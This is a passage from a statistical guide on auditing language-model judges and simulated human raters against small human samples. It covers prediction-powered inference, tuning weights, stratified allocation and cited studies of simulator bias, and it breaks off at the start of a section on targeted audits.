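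The simulator must not have learned from the audit sample. If the auditor rewrites the simulator's prompt until it matches the 300 human verdicts, the gaps between simulated and human verdicts will be smaller in the sample than in the rest of the pool, and the correction will be too small. The auditor can avoid this by tuning the simulator on other judgments, or by splitting the sample so that each judgment corrects only a simulator tuned without it. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, also warns that companies often update their models without notice. If one version judged the audited conversations and a later version judged the rest, the measured gap may not apply to the rest.

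The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how much the gaps vary:

variance = (1 − *n*/*N*) × (variance of the gaps)/*n*

The first factor is 0.97 here, close enough to 1 to ignore. The gap is −1 in 8% of conversations, +1 in 1% and 0 in the other 91%, so its variance is 0.09 − 0.07² = 0.0851. The standard error is √(0.0851/300) = 0.0168, or 1.7 percentage points.

Without the simulator, the auditor would average the 300 human verdicts, which have a variance of 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.2499, giving a standard error of 2.9 points. Reaching a standard error of 1.7 points this way would take 300 × 0.2499/0.0851, or about 881 human verdicts. This is the effective sample size, and it is large because people's votes split almost evenly while 91% of the gaps are zero.

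Even so, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 52%. It excludes the simulator's 56%, which suggests that the simulator's estimate is too high. But it includes 50%, so we can't tell from the audit which assistant people prefer.

The interval also applies only to these 10,000 conversations. Mozer distinguishes them from the wider population they came from, such as all the conversations users might have had. A claim about that population must also allow for chance in which 10,000 ended up in the pool. In the worked example, this raises the standard error only slightly, from 1.66 points (with the factor of 0.97 included) to 1.73. The increase would matter more if the audit were a larger share of the pool.

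### How much weight to give the simulator

The correction can make the estimate less precise. If a simulator contradicts people on every conversation, every gap is −1 or +1, and the gaps have four times the variance of the human votes. The corrected estimate is still unbiased, but 300 audited judgments make it only as precise as an average of 75 human votes, so the auditor would have done better to ignore the simulator and average all 300.

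The remedy is a tuning weight, λ, that controls how much the simulator contributes:

tuned estimate = λ × (average of *z* over all items) + average of (*y* − λ*z*) over the audited items

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary correction, and with λ = 0 it is the plain human average. The tuned estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, so the auditor can choose the one with the smallest variance. That variance is

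[Var(*y*) − 2λ Cov(*y*, *z*) + λ² Var(*z*)]/*n*

and it is smallest at λ = Cov(*y*, *z*)/Var(*z*). Putting this value back in gives

smallest variance = Var(*y*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*, so effective sample size = *n*/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated verdicts. In the worked example, λ comes to 0.83 and ρ² to 0.69, and tuning raises the effective sample size from 881 to about 957. For the simulator that always contradicts people, the best λ is −1, which turns it into a perfect predictor.

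*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) popularised the untuned correction in machine learning, and its follow-up, PPI++, added the tuning weight. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its estimate of an average is the difference estimator, and Mozer shows that PPI++ has the same formula as the generalized regression estimator from survey statistics. The newer work's additions include methods for regression coefficients and quantiles, and accessible software. But auditors who know only the newer name may miss fifty years of results on how to draw the sample.

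Tuning matters most when the human judgments are noisy. Suppose the auditor has only one rater per conversation, and raters disagree with the majority 20% of the time. The gaps then vary as much as the votes (both have a variance of 0.25), so the untuned correction gains nothing. With the best weight, about 0.5, 300 judgments give as much precision as about 398 would without the correction.

The following figures show how the value of 300 judgments depends on agreement. They assume that people and simulator each pick A and B equally often:

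| Agreement | Effective sample size, untuned | Effective sample size, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 188 | 313 |
| 75% | 300 | 400 |
| 85% | 500 | 588 |
| 91% | 833 | 916 |
| 95% | 1,500 | 1,579 |

When agreement is below 75%, the untuned correction is worse than using no simulator. The tuned correction is never worse if the auditor knows the right weight, but in practice the auditor has to estimate the weight from the same sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* cites studies in which this estimation added substantial uncertainty when there were few human labels.

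### How many human judgments to collect

An auditor planning a study can run the calculation backwards. Kim starts from *n**, the number of human judgments that a conventional study would need, and asks how few will do if a simulator judges *N* items. *R*² is an estimate of ρ², the squared correlation between people's ratings and the best prediction of them from the simulator's. Kim's formula for equal inclusion probabilities can be rearranged as

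*n* = *n**(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n**/*N*)

In Kim's example, the study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and *R*² is 0.70. With 2,000 simulated ratings, the formula gives 60/0.93, or 65 human ratings. With 400 simulated ratings, it gives 93.

As *N* grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the requirement falls towards a floor of *n**(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example. More simulated ratings cannot lower it past this floor, because they contain no information about the part of people's judgments that the simulator fails to predict. With a weak simulator, the floor is close to the original requirement. For a target of 100, Kim finds that doubling the simulated ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the human requirement from 95 to 92 when *R*² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when *R*² is 0.8.

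The developer in the worked example would need about 337 human judgments to match the precision of 1,000, which would cost $1,685 instead of $5,000. That assumes each judgment is the majority verdict of a panel. With single raters who disagree with the majority 20% of the time, *R*² falls from 0.69 to 0.25 and the developer would need about 772 judgments.

The formula needs a value for *R*² before the main study begins, usually from a pilot. A small or unrepresentative pilot may give too high a value, in which case the study will collect too few human ratings. For example, suppose a study assumes an *R*² of 0.70 and collects 65 human ratings alongside 2,000 simulated ones. If the true *R*² is 0.50, the study will be only as precise as one with about 126 human ratings and no simulated ones. Kim recommends planning with a conservatively low value or checking the formula's result across a plausible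 range of values.

### Gains in real studies

Gains in studies of human behaviour have been much smaller than in the worked example. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. A correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and human answers would produce a gain of that size.

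In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested corrections to simulated averages for three questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, taken from two large American surveys. They simulated respondents in four ways, such as giving a model a person's demographic details or training it on earlier answers. They then used 100 human answers per question to correct the averages.

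Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. The tuned correction reduced this to between 3% and 5%. The corrections did much less for precision. The untuned one lowered the effective sample size in every case, by 14% to 73%. The tuned one raised it by 1% to 14%, which is at most the equivalent of 14 more answers when there were 100 human answers. The gains were small because the tuned correction gave the simulator average weights of only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions. Its estimates were accurate mainly because they relied on the human answers and almost ignored the simulator.

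Krsteski and colleagues used small models that are now old, so newer, larger ones may well do better. They also found that it was usually better to use human answers to correct a simulator than to train it. When they divided 1,000 answers between the two, the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Part of the problem is that people's own answers are noisy, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains for tasks such as labelling texts and images, where people disagree less. This suggests that simulated raters would help more than simulated survey respondents.

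### The factor-of-two limit

Better statistics can't raise these gains much. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the case where a language model judges another model's answers and the true verdict is yes or no. They proved that, with random sampling, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat the tuned correction, so any such method can multiply the effective size of the human sample by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

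Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective sample size, even with unlimited judgments.

A test with 1,000 answers shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model under test gets 100 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 errors. The judge is most useful if all its errors are false alarms, so that it flags the 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Half of its flags are then mistaken, and only people can tell which. In this case, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, each human label is only as informative as 1.25 labels.

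The limit applies when the thing being counted is rarer than the judge's errors, as is often the case in safety tests. If 2% of a chatbot's responses are harmful and the judge misclassifies 5% of responses, the judge can at most halve the human work. The limit does not apply to the worked example, where the simulator agrees with people 91% of the time and B's share is 49%. There, tuning multiplied the sample by 3.2.

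High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human checks needed, either. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are correct and the judge approves a random 95% of all the answers without reading any. The judge is right 90.5% of the time and its average is unbiased, but its verdicts are useless for estimating the model's accuracy because they don't depend on which answers are correct.

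Dorner and colleagues then measured the largest possible savings on existing data. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with an answer key, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never exceeded it.

If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model under test, the cap on savings rises from two to four, so tasks that are easier to check than to do may offer larger savings. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities also consistently increased savings on MMLU, though not above two for the strongest models. Giving some items a higher chance of being checked may also help, but the gain is not assured. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) found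 that purely random selection often gave slightly narrower intervals than a rule that gave half its weight to the model's uncertainty.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compared a judge-based method with a plain random audit. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The answer key stood in for human labels. The random audit used the labels to measure the model's accuracy directly. The judge-based method used them to measure how often the judge accepted correct and incorrect answers, and then used those rates to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate.

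Using a judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a direct audit would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it took four times as many labels as a direct audit. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no pair saved labels. The main reason was that several judges accepted many incorrect answers. A judge can do this and still have high overall accuracy when most answers are correct.

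These figures overstate the judge's value in one respect, because the auditor may not be able to obtain the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for checking it, and the figures leave out the work of finding those answers. But they also understate its value, because this correction has no tuning weight. With one, the auditor could have relied less on a poor judge, and the worst pairs should have ended up near break-even instead of needing four times the labels. The result is a good reason not to assume that a judge saves work, but it does not show that judges are worthless in the other 50 pairs.

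Running the judge also costs money, so even in the six successful pairs it was cheaper overall only if human labels cost more than a certain amount. That amount ranged from about $0.09 per label in the best pair to $21.55 in the worst. At $5 per label, the judge would have been worth using in five of the six.

### Whether people alone would do

Hullman and colleagues object that by the time researchers have enough human data to measure a simulator's bias reliably, they may have enough to answer their question without the simulator.

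Measuring the simulator's bias often takes fewer human judgments than measuring people's preferences directly. If it took as many, the objection would be decisive. In the worked example, the developer can use 300 human judgments to estimate the simulator's average gap with a standard error of 1.7 points, or to estimate people's preferences directly with a standard error of 2.9 points. The gap is easier to measure because it varies less. To get the same precision from people alone, the developer would have to buy 581 more judgments for $2,905. Even at a cent each, 10,000 simulated verdicts cost $100, and here the developer already has them.

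The objection is largely right when the simulator predicts people poorly. Krsteski and colleagues gained at most the equivalent of 14 extra answers, and asking 14 more people is usually easier than building and correcting a simulation. The objection is also right when the human result is lopsided. If 210 of 300 people preferred A, the developer would not need a narrower interval to choose.

Even if the simulator adds no precision, a developer who has already drawn a conclusion from simulated judgments has a reason to compare them with the human judgments. The human average estimates what people prefer, but the comparison also shows which way the simulator errs, which the developer needs to know before using it on the next version.

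### One correction for the whole pool

A single correction fixes the overall average but can leave large errors in the groups within it. In the worked example, the random audit lowers B's share by about 7 points. The simulator had overstated B's share by 40 points in the dialect conversations and by 2.5 points in the ordinary ones. Applying the same correction to both groups would leave B's share 33 points too high in the dialect conversations and 4.5 points too low in the ordinary ones.

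The estimated difference between those two groups would be wrong by 37.5 points both before and after the correction. Mozer shows that whenever an auditor applies one pooled correction to two groups, the correction cancels out of the comparison between them, and collecting more human judgments does not shrink the remaining error. Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version in the diet survey. One overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they examined but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

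Mozer's solution is to correct each group with its own audited items. This removes the bias, but a random audit gives each group human judgments in proportion to its size. With about 15 dialect conversations among the 300, the estimated gap for that group would have a standard error of about 13 points, so its 95% interval would extend roughly 25 points either way.

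## Stratified audits

A random audit of 300 judgments contains 15 conversations in non-standard dialect on average, but a particular draw could easily contain 8 or 22. In a stratified audit, the auditor sets this number in advance and draws a separate random sample from each stratum. Each stratum then gets its own correction:

corrected estimate = simulator's average + Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × (average gap in stratum *h*)

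Here *N*ₕ is the number of items in stratum *h*, the gap is the human verdict minus the simulated one, and Σ is the sum over the strata.

The weights *N*ₕ/*N* matter whenever inclusion probabilities differ between strata. Suppose the auditor collects 100 judgments from each of the three groups in the worked example and finds average gaps of −2.5 points for ordinary conversations, −20 for advice and −40 for dialect. A plain average over the 300 judgments gives a gap of −21 points and an estimate of 35% for B's share. Weighting the gaps by group size gives −7 points and the correct share, 49%.

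The standard error of the estimate is

√[ Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × *S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ ]

where *n*ₕ is the number of judgments in the stratum and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the gap there. (This ignores the small gain from never drawing the same conversation twice.) *S*ₕ is 0.22 for ordinary conversations, 0.40 for advice and 0.49 for dialect.

### Three ways to divide the judgments

The auditor still has to decide how many judgments each stratum gets. There are three standard rules:

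- Proportional allocation follows the size of the stratum: *n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ/*N*.
- Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number.
- Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, follows size times standard deviation: *n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ. For a fixed total, it gives the smallest standard error.

In the worked example, the products *N*ₕ*S*ₕ for Neyman allocation are about 1,778 for ordinary conversations, 600 for advice and 245 for dialect. Ordinary conversations account for 68% of the total, so they get 203 of the 300 judgments.

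| Design | Ordinary | Advice | Dialect | Standard error, B's share | Effective sample size | Standard error, dialect gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 240 | about 45 | about 15 | 1.68 points | 881 | 12.6 points |
| Proportional | 240 | 45 | 15 | 1.59 points | 993 | 12.6 points |
| Neyman | 203 | 69 | 28 | 1.51 points | 1,090 | 9.3 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.89 points | 698 | 4.9 points |

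To match the precision of the random audit, the auditor would need about 266 judgments under proportional allocation, 242 under Neyman allocation and 379 under equal allocation. At $5 per judgment, Neyman allocation saves about $290 compared with the random audit.

That helps, but it does not answer the developer's question. With an estimate of 49%, the 95% interval under Neyman allocation still runs from 46% to 52%. Bringing the whole interval below 50% would take about 2,050 judgments, or about 2,460 in a random audit. Either audit would cost far more than the $1,500 budget.

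### Overall precision and small groups

Of the four designs, equal allocation gives the worst estimate of B's overall share and the best estimate for the dialect group. It assigns only 100 judgments to the ordinary conversations, which make up 80% of the pool, so that group contributes 88% of the variance of the overall estimate. Neyman allocation assigns only 28 judgments to the dialect group because an error there has little effect on the overall estimate. The 95% interval for the simulator's overstatement of B in that group is then 22 to 58 points, compared with 30 to 50 under equal allocation.

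The auditor should aim for a precise total if the developer claims that people prefer B overall, but needs enough judgments from each group of users if the claim is that B does well with every group. Comparing groups also requires enough judgments from each. The standard error of the difference between the dialect and ordinary gaps is 12.7 points under proportional allocation and 5.4 under equal allocation.

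Guaranteeing the small group a minimum number of judgments resolves most of this conflict. If the auditor reserves 50 judgments for dialect and divides the other 250 among the remaining groups by Neyman's rule, the standard error of B's share is 1.54 points, barely above the optimum, and the standard error of the dialect gap falls to 6.9 points. If the auditor reserves 100, the dialect gap is measured as precisely as under equal allocation, and the overall standard error is 1.70 points, about the same as in a random audit.

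The minimum sample for each group should depend on what the auditor has to show. For example, ruling out a divergence rate above 5% in a group takes about 60 judgments from that group, even if none diverge.

### Where the gain comes from

The variance of the gaps in the worked example, 0.0851, splits into three parts:

- 0.0096 comes from differences between the groups' average gaps. Proportional allocation removes this part, because each group's share of the sample no longer depends on luck.
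- 0.0067 comes from differences between the groups' standard deviations. Neyman allocation removes this part as well.
- 0.0688 remains whatever the allocation.

Strata therefore help only if the simulator's errors differ between them. In an ordinary survey, good strata separate people who give different answers, but an audit doesn't need a separate stratum for a group in which nearly everyone prefers A if the simulator also picks A for that group.

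*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives this result for randomised trials in which a language model scores essays and people score a subset. It also reports simulations of 810 scenarios with 1,000 essays in four strata. Proportional allocation reduced the variance when the model's average error differed between strata. Neyman allocation reduced it further when the spread of the errors differed, especially when people scored few essays. When neither differed, stratifying did not reduce the variance, and at worst raised it slightly. These are best-case results for Neyman allocation, because the simulations used the true standard deviations, which a real auditor would not know.

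Sampling strata at different rates often saves few human ratings. Kim considers two strata of 500 items each and a study that needs the precision of 200 human ratings. If the simulator's ratings explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in one stratum and 30% in the other, the design with the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Using the same inclusion probability in both would take about 101. Across the cases Kim examined, the saving reached 12.9% when the simulator explained 80% of the variance in one stratum and 10% in the other. When it explained 60% and 30%, the saving was just over 2%.

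Kim's percentages cover only the gain from replacing equal inclusion probabilities with unequal ones, which in the worked example lowers the number of judgments required from 266 to 242. They exclude the gain from fixing each stratum's share of the sample, which lowers that number from 300 to 266.

Compared with simple random sampling, a poor allocation of labels across strata can increase an audit's error much more than a good one reduces it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sorted GPT-5.5's answers to the MMLU-Pro questions into strata by the model's reported confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits of its accuracy. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

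Equal allocation did so badly because most answers fell into a few high-confidence strata, while it put many of the labels in nearly empty ones. An auditor using it would need more than three times as many labels to match proportional allocation. The labels came from an answer key and the study did not correct a simulator's verdicts here, so the figures isolate the effect of allocation and do not measure human disagreement.

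### When the standard deviations are unknown

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of the gap in each stratum, which the auditor can't know before seeing human judgments. One solution is to use part of the budget for a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes a pilot that collects ten labels per stratum and uses the results to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

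In the worked example, the true divergence rate among ordinary conversations is 5%, so a pilot of ten has a 60% chance of containing no divergence. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the auditor would check no more of these conversations, though they make up 80% of the pool. To prevent this, the method adds half a divergence and half an agreement to the pilot counts, which turns 0 divergences in 10 into an estimated rate of 4.5%.

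The auditor also can't simply pool the pilot with the later judgments, because the pooled estimate tends to understate divergence. A stratum whose pilot happens to contain few divergences gets few further judgments, so its low pilot rate keeps most of its weight in the average. A stratum whose pilot happens to contain many gets a large second sample, which dilutes the high pilot rate.

The auditor can fix this by counting the pilot items as they are and using the second sample only to estimate the rest of the stratum. If the auditor revises the inclusion probabilities several times, *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) provides weights and confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples. The method does not need fixed strata, but every item must keep some chance of selection in each round.

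An auditor who guesses the standard deviations doesn't need a pilot, but bad guesses can allocate the checks poorly. If the auditor assumed that the simulator errs on 1 in 400 ordinary conversations when the true rate is 1 in 20, Neyman's rule would assign 96 judgments to ordinary conversations, 145 to advice and 59 to dialect. The standard error of B's share would then be 1.9 points, larger than in a random audit.

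Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that this happens with real data. They used existing human judgments of whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported the systems' answers. They sorted each system's answers by an automatic score and set the allocation from the uncertainty the scores implied. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%. For another system, it increased the error by 71.7%.

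In that worst case, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied almost no uncertainty, so the rule cut the stratum's share from 25 labels to 5. But people had approved only 77% of the answers there. In the best case, people had given the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest strata, so moving labels elsewhere lost nothing.

Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from a pilot and then moderating it. This beat allocation by scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on data about which of two answers people preferred. When they pooled the pilot labels with later ones for the 19 systems, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

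Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, which seems right for most audits. It requires no guesses about the simulator, and in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Neyman allocation was only slightly better even with perfect information. An auditor who also cares about small groups can set a minimum sample size for each.

### Stratified prediction-powered inference

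Stratified prediction-powered inference combines strata with the tuning weight λ. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give each stratum its own weight:

estimate = Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × [ λₕ × (average of *z* over all items in *h*) + average of (*y* − λₕ*z*) over the audited items in *h* ]

As before, *y* is the human verdict and *z* the simulated one. When every λₕ equals 1, this is the stratified correction at the start of this section. When the pool is much larger than the audit sample, the earlier formula for the best λ applies within each stratum. If a simulator judges answers to factual questions well but cooking advice poorly, separate weights let the auditor rely on it for the factual questions and mostly ignore it for the cooking advice.

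Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, proportional stratification never makes the estimate less precise than it would be without stratification. They tested the method on three datasets, each divided into ten strata by the automatic rater's score. On one, where the task was to judge whether summaries were faithful to their source documents, 300 human ratings combined with automatic ratings gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone. Part of that gain came from using automatic ratings at all, but the stratified method also gave narrower intervals than the unstratified one.

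Stratifying by the simulator's score can make the correction almost redundant. In the worked example, the auditor could use the simulator's verdict to define two strata, the 5,600 conversations where it picks B and the 4,400 where it picks A. Every simulated verdict within a stratum is then the same, so subtracting it doesn't reduce the spread. The auditor can average the human votes in each stratum and weight the averages by stratum size. Under proportional allocation, the effective sample size is 957, the same as with the best tuned correction in a random audit.

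Liu and colleagues' results fit this. On the preference data, drawing the same number of labels without score strata raised the squared error by 7% to 62%. With ten strata per group, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%. Estimating a separate weight in each stratum from the audited labels increased the error by 3% to 9%, because each stratum had so few labels.

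Adding more strata has the same drawback. One of their datasets was divided into 40 strata, and when 100 labels were spread across them, 30 strata got only two labels each. Using half as many strata reduced the error.

### Choosing strata from evidence about simulators

An auditor can define strata using anything known about every item before collecting human judgments, including the simulator's output. The sorting does not have to be accurate. If software misses some dialect conversations, the overall estimate remains valid, but the estimate for the "dialect" stratum describes only the conversations the software flagged.

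Good strata separate items on which the simulator errs differently, and studies of simulated people offer some guidance on choosing them. One of the largest, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really* (Pew Research Center, September 2026), compared three surveys from January, March and April 2026 with simulated versions of them.

Pew Research Center created a "digital twin" for each respondent: 6,700 in the first survey, 3,398 in the second and 4,981 in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 played each twin from a profile containing the respondent's demographic details, voting history and answers to 71 earlier questions, plus observations that GPT-5.1 had generated about them. It answered one question at a time and could see the twin's previous answers.

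On average, the simulated percentages differed from the human ones by 12.4 points. The gap was 16.1 points for Republicans, 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 13.6 for Democrats. College graduates had the smallest average gap, at 11.9 points. Small human samples add some noise to these figures, but that can't explain the gap for Republicans, who are a large group.

These averages ignore the direction of the errors, which matters a lot for choosing strata. For example, 97% of simulated Hispanic adults said they were likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 42% of real ones. Among all other adults, 22% of simulated and 25% of real respondents said so. Ethnicity would therefore be a very good variable to stratify by for that question.

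Stratifying by party would work better for a question about billionaires. The simulation estimated that 86% of Democrats consider billionaires bad for the country, when the true figure was 45%, but it slightly underestimated the share of Republicans who do. Strata that suit one question may therefore be of little use for another.

The first survey had 8,512 respondents, too many for Pew to simulate within its budget, so Pew drew a sample of 6,700. It kept every non-Hispanic Asian respondent because that group was small, and adjusted the weights afterwards.

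*Lost in Simulation* provides evidence about conversations from τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order while a language model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, and GPT-4o was always the agent. In the United States, the researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of age and dialect, except older dialect speakers, of whom there were 22. They recruited about 40 young adults in each of the other countries.

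Their calibration error is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers across the difficulty levels. These were the results:

| Group | Agent's success rate with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
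| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects is large, and the gap in success rates remained statistically significant after the study accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries are less certain. With 40 people per group and four conversations each, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of about 5 points by chance, so the 2-point difference between Kenya and Nigeria is weak evidence of a real difference.

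Task difficulty also looks like a good basis for strata, because the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on easier ones. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, since each task's simulated success rate came from just five runs, and the agent may have failed all five on some tasks by bad luck.

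Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test on the same benchmark, with 451 people, 165 airline and retail tasks and 31 simulators. Three separate groups of people completed every task with the same agent, then rated the conversation. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of its similarity to people: communication style, how it shared information, how it sought clarification, how it reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

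The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with real people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also rated the agent differently than people did. GPT-5.1 overstated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, but slightly understated how well it had completed its tasks. An auditor who asks people about several qualities should therefore estimate a separate correction for each.

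Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. This amounts to an audit stratified by domain and difficulty. Tasks can be sorted this way before people take part, because simulated runs provide an estimate of difficulty.

Most of this evidence concerns simulators that play people, while the simulator in the worked example rates conversations. Dialect and difficulty are reasonable first guesses for strata when auditing that kind of simulator too, but the auditor should check whether the gaps differ across the strata.

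### A divergence that cuts across the strata

Auditors choose strata based on what they already suspect, but the simulator may fail for a reason nobody thought of. Suppose it misreads sarcasm, and its errors have nothing to do with advice or dialect. One conversation in ten is sarcastic in every group, for a total of 1,000. In 700 of those, the simulator picks B while people prefer A. It is right in the other 9,300 conversations. B's share is again 56% in the simulator's judgments and 49% in people's.

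The corrected estimate is still right on average under all three allocations, because that requires only random selection within strata. But stratifying no longer adds precision. The gap has the same average (−7 points) and the same standard deviation in every group, so Neyman and proportional allocation are identical. Both have a standard error of 1.47 points, the same as a random audit, while equal allocation has a standard error of 2.08 points. This agrees with Fisch and colleagues' simulation of two identical strata, where stratified and unstratified methods performed alike.

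The breakdown by group would also be misleading. The simulator overstates B by 70 points in sarcastic conversations and not at all in the others, but the breakdown would correctly show an overstatement of about 7 points for every kind of user. The auditor might then conclude that the simulator has a mild, uniform bias.

Some real divergences are nearly this widespread. Pew Research Center found that on 47% of questions, no simulated respondent chose at least one of the available answers, which never happened with real respondents. In the simulation, 98% of Americans thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, but the true figure was 42%. Splitting the sample into men and women would have helped little overall, since the average gaps for the two groups were 12.4 and 12.6 points.

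*Lost in Simulation* found a similar result for politeness. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, while people used them in 20%. This difference was larger than any between the groups of people.

An unsuspected failure can also be confined to one large stratum, and spending more of the judgments on other strata then makes it harder to find. If 50 bad cases are all among the 8,000 ordinary conversations, the chance of catching at least one is 78% under proportional allocation, 72% under Neyman allocation and 47% under equal allocation.

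The best protection is to read the conversations on which people and the simulator disagree, whichever stratum they come from. In the sarcasm example, an audit of 300 would contain about 21 such disagreements, all on sarcastic conversations, and an attentive reader would probably notice the pattern. The auditor could then make sarcasm a stratum in the next audit. With proportional allocation, the standard error would fall from 1.47 points to 0.84, so 300 judgments would be as informative as about 930 in a random audit. But the auditor would first have to find the sarcastic conversations among all 10,000, and the simulator may not be much help because it mistakes sarcasm for praise.

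## Audits aimed at disagreement and uncertainty

A targeted audit uses signs of uncertainty in the simulated verdicts to choose which ones people should check. The auditor therefore does not have to suspect a specific problem in advance, as they would when stratifying a sample by sarcasm.

### Three signs of doubt

The first sign is the simulator's stated confidence. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label a text and then state the probability that its label was correct. They preferred this to the probabilities the model computes internally for each word, citing evidence that stated probabilities match accuracy better. Getting the stated probability takes only one more question to the same model.

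The second sign is variation: the verdict changes when the auditor repeats or rewords the question. Repeating the question can reveal very little. Chen and colleagues ran their persuasion test three times, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave the same answer every time on 94.5% of the replies. It misjudged 45.6% of replies, so it must have repeated a wrong answer on roughly 40%. The researchers used a setting that keeps answers nearly fixed, and a looser one would have produced more variation.

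Rewording the prompt changed far more answers but was hardly better at showing which ones were wrong. When the same model judged replies as an outside observer instead of as the person who had posted, its answers matched on only 41% of them. Its error rates under the two wordings imply that its original answer was wrong on about 49% of the replies where the two answers differed and 41% of those where they matched. An auditor who checked the replies where the answers differed would therefore find errors only slightly more often than one who checked replies at random.

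The third sign is disagreement between different simulators. The auditor has to run a second model on every item, but comparing the two models' judgments can expose errors that the first model makes confidently and consistently, as long as the second does not make the same errors.

### The argument for targeting

If the simulator's errors are more common on some items than on others, and the signal is stronger where they are more common, an audit that follows the signal will find more divergences per human judgment than a random audit.

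The first premise is rarely in doubt, because error rates differ so much between dialects, topics and levels of difficulty. The second is an empirical claim about a particular signal and simulator. Even if both hold, they show only that targeting finds more divergences. Estimating the total number of divergences also requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

In the worked example, suppose the developer runs a second simulator and it disagrees with the first on 1,500 of the 10,000 conversations. Of the first simulator's 900 divergences, 450 are in these disputed conversations (a rate of 30%) and 450 are in the 8,500 undisputed ones (5.3%). For simplicity, suppose that in each group of 450, the first simulator picks B and people prefer A in 400 cases, and the reverse is true in 50.

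The developer can spend the 300 human judgments in several ways:

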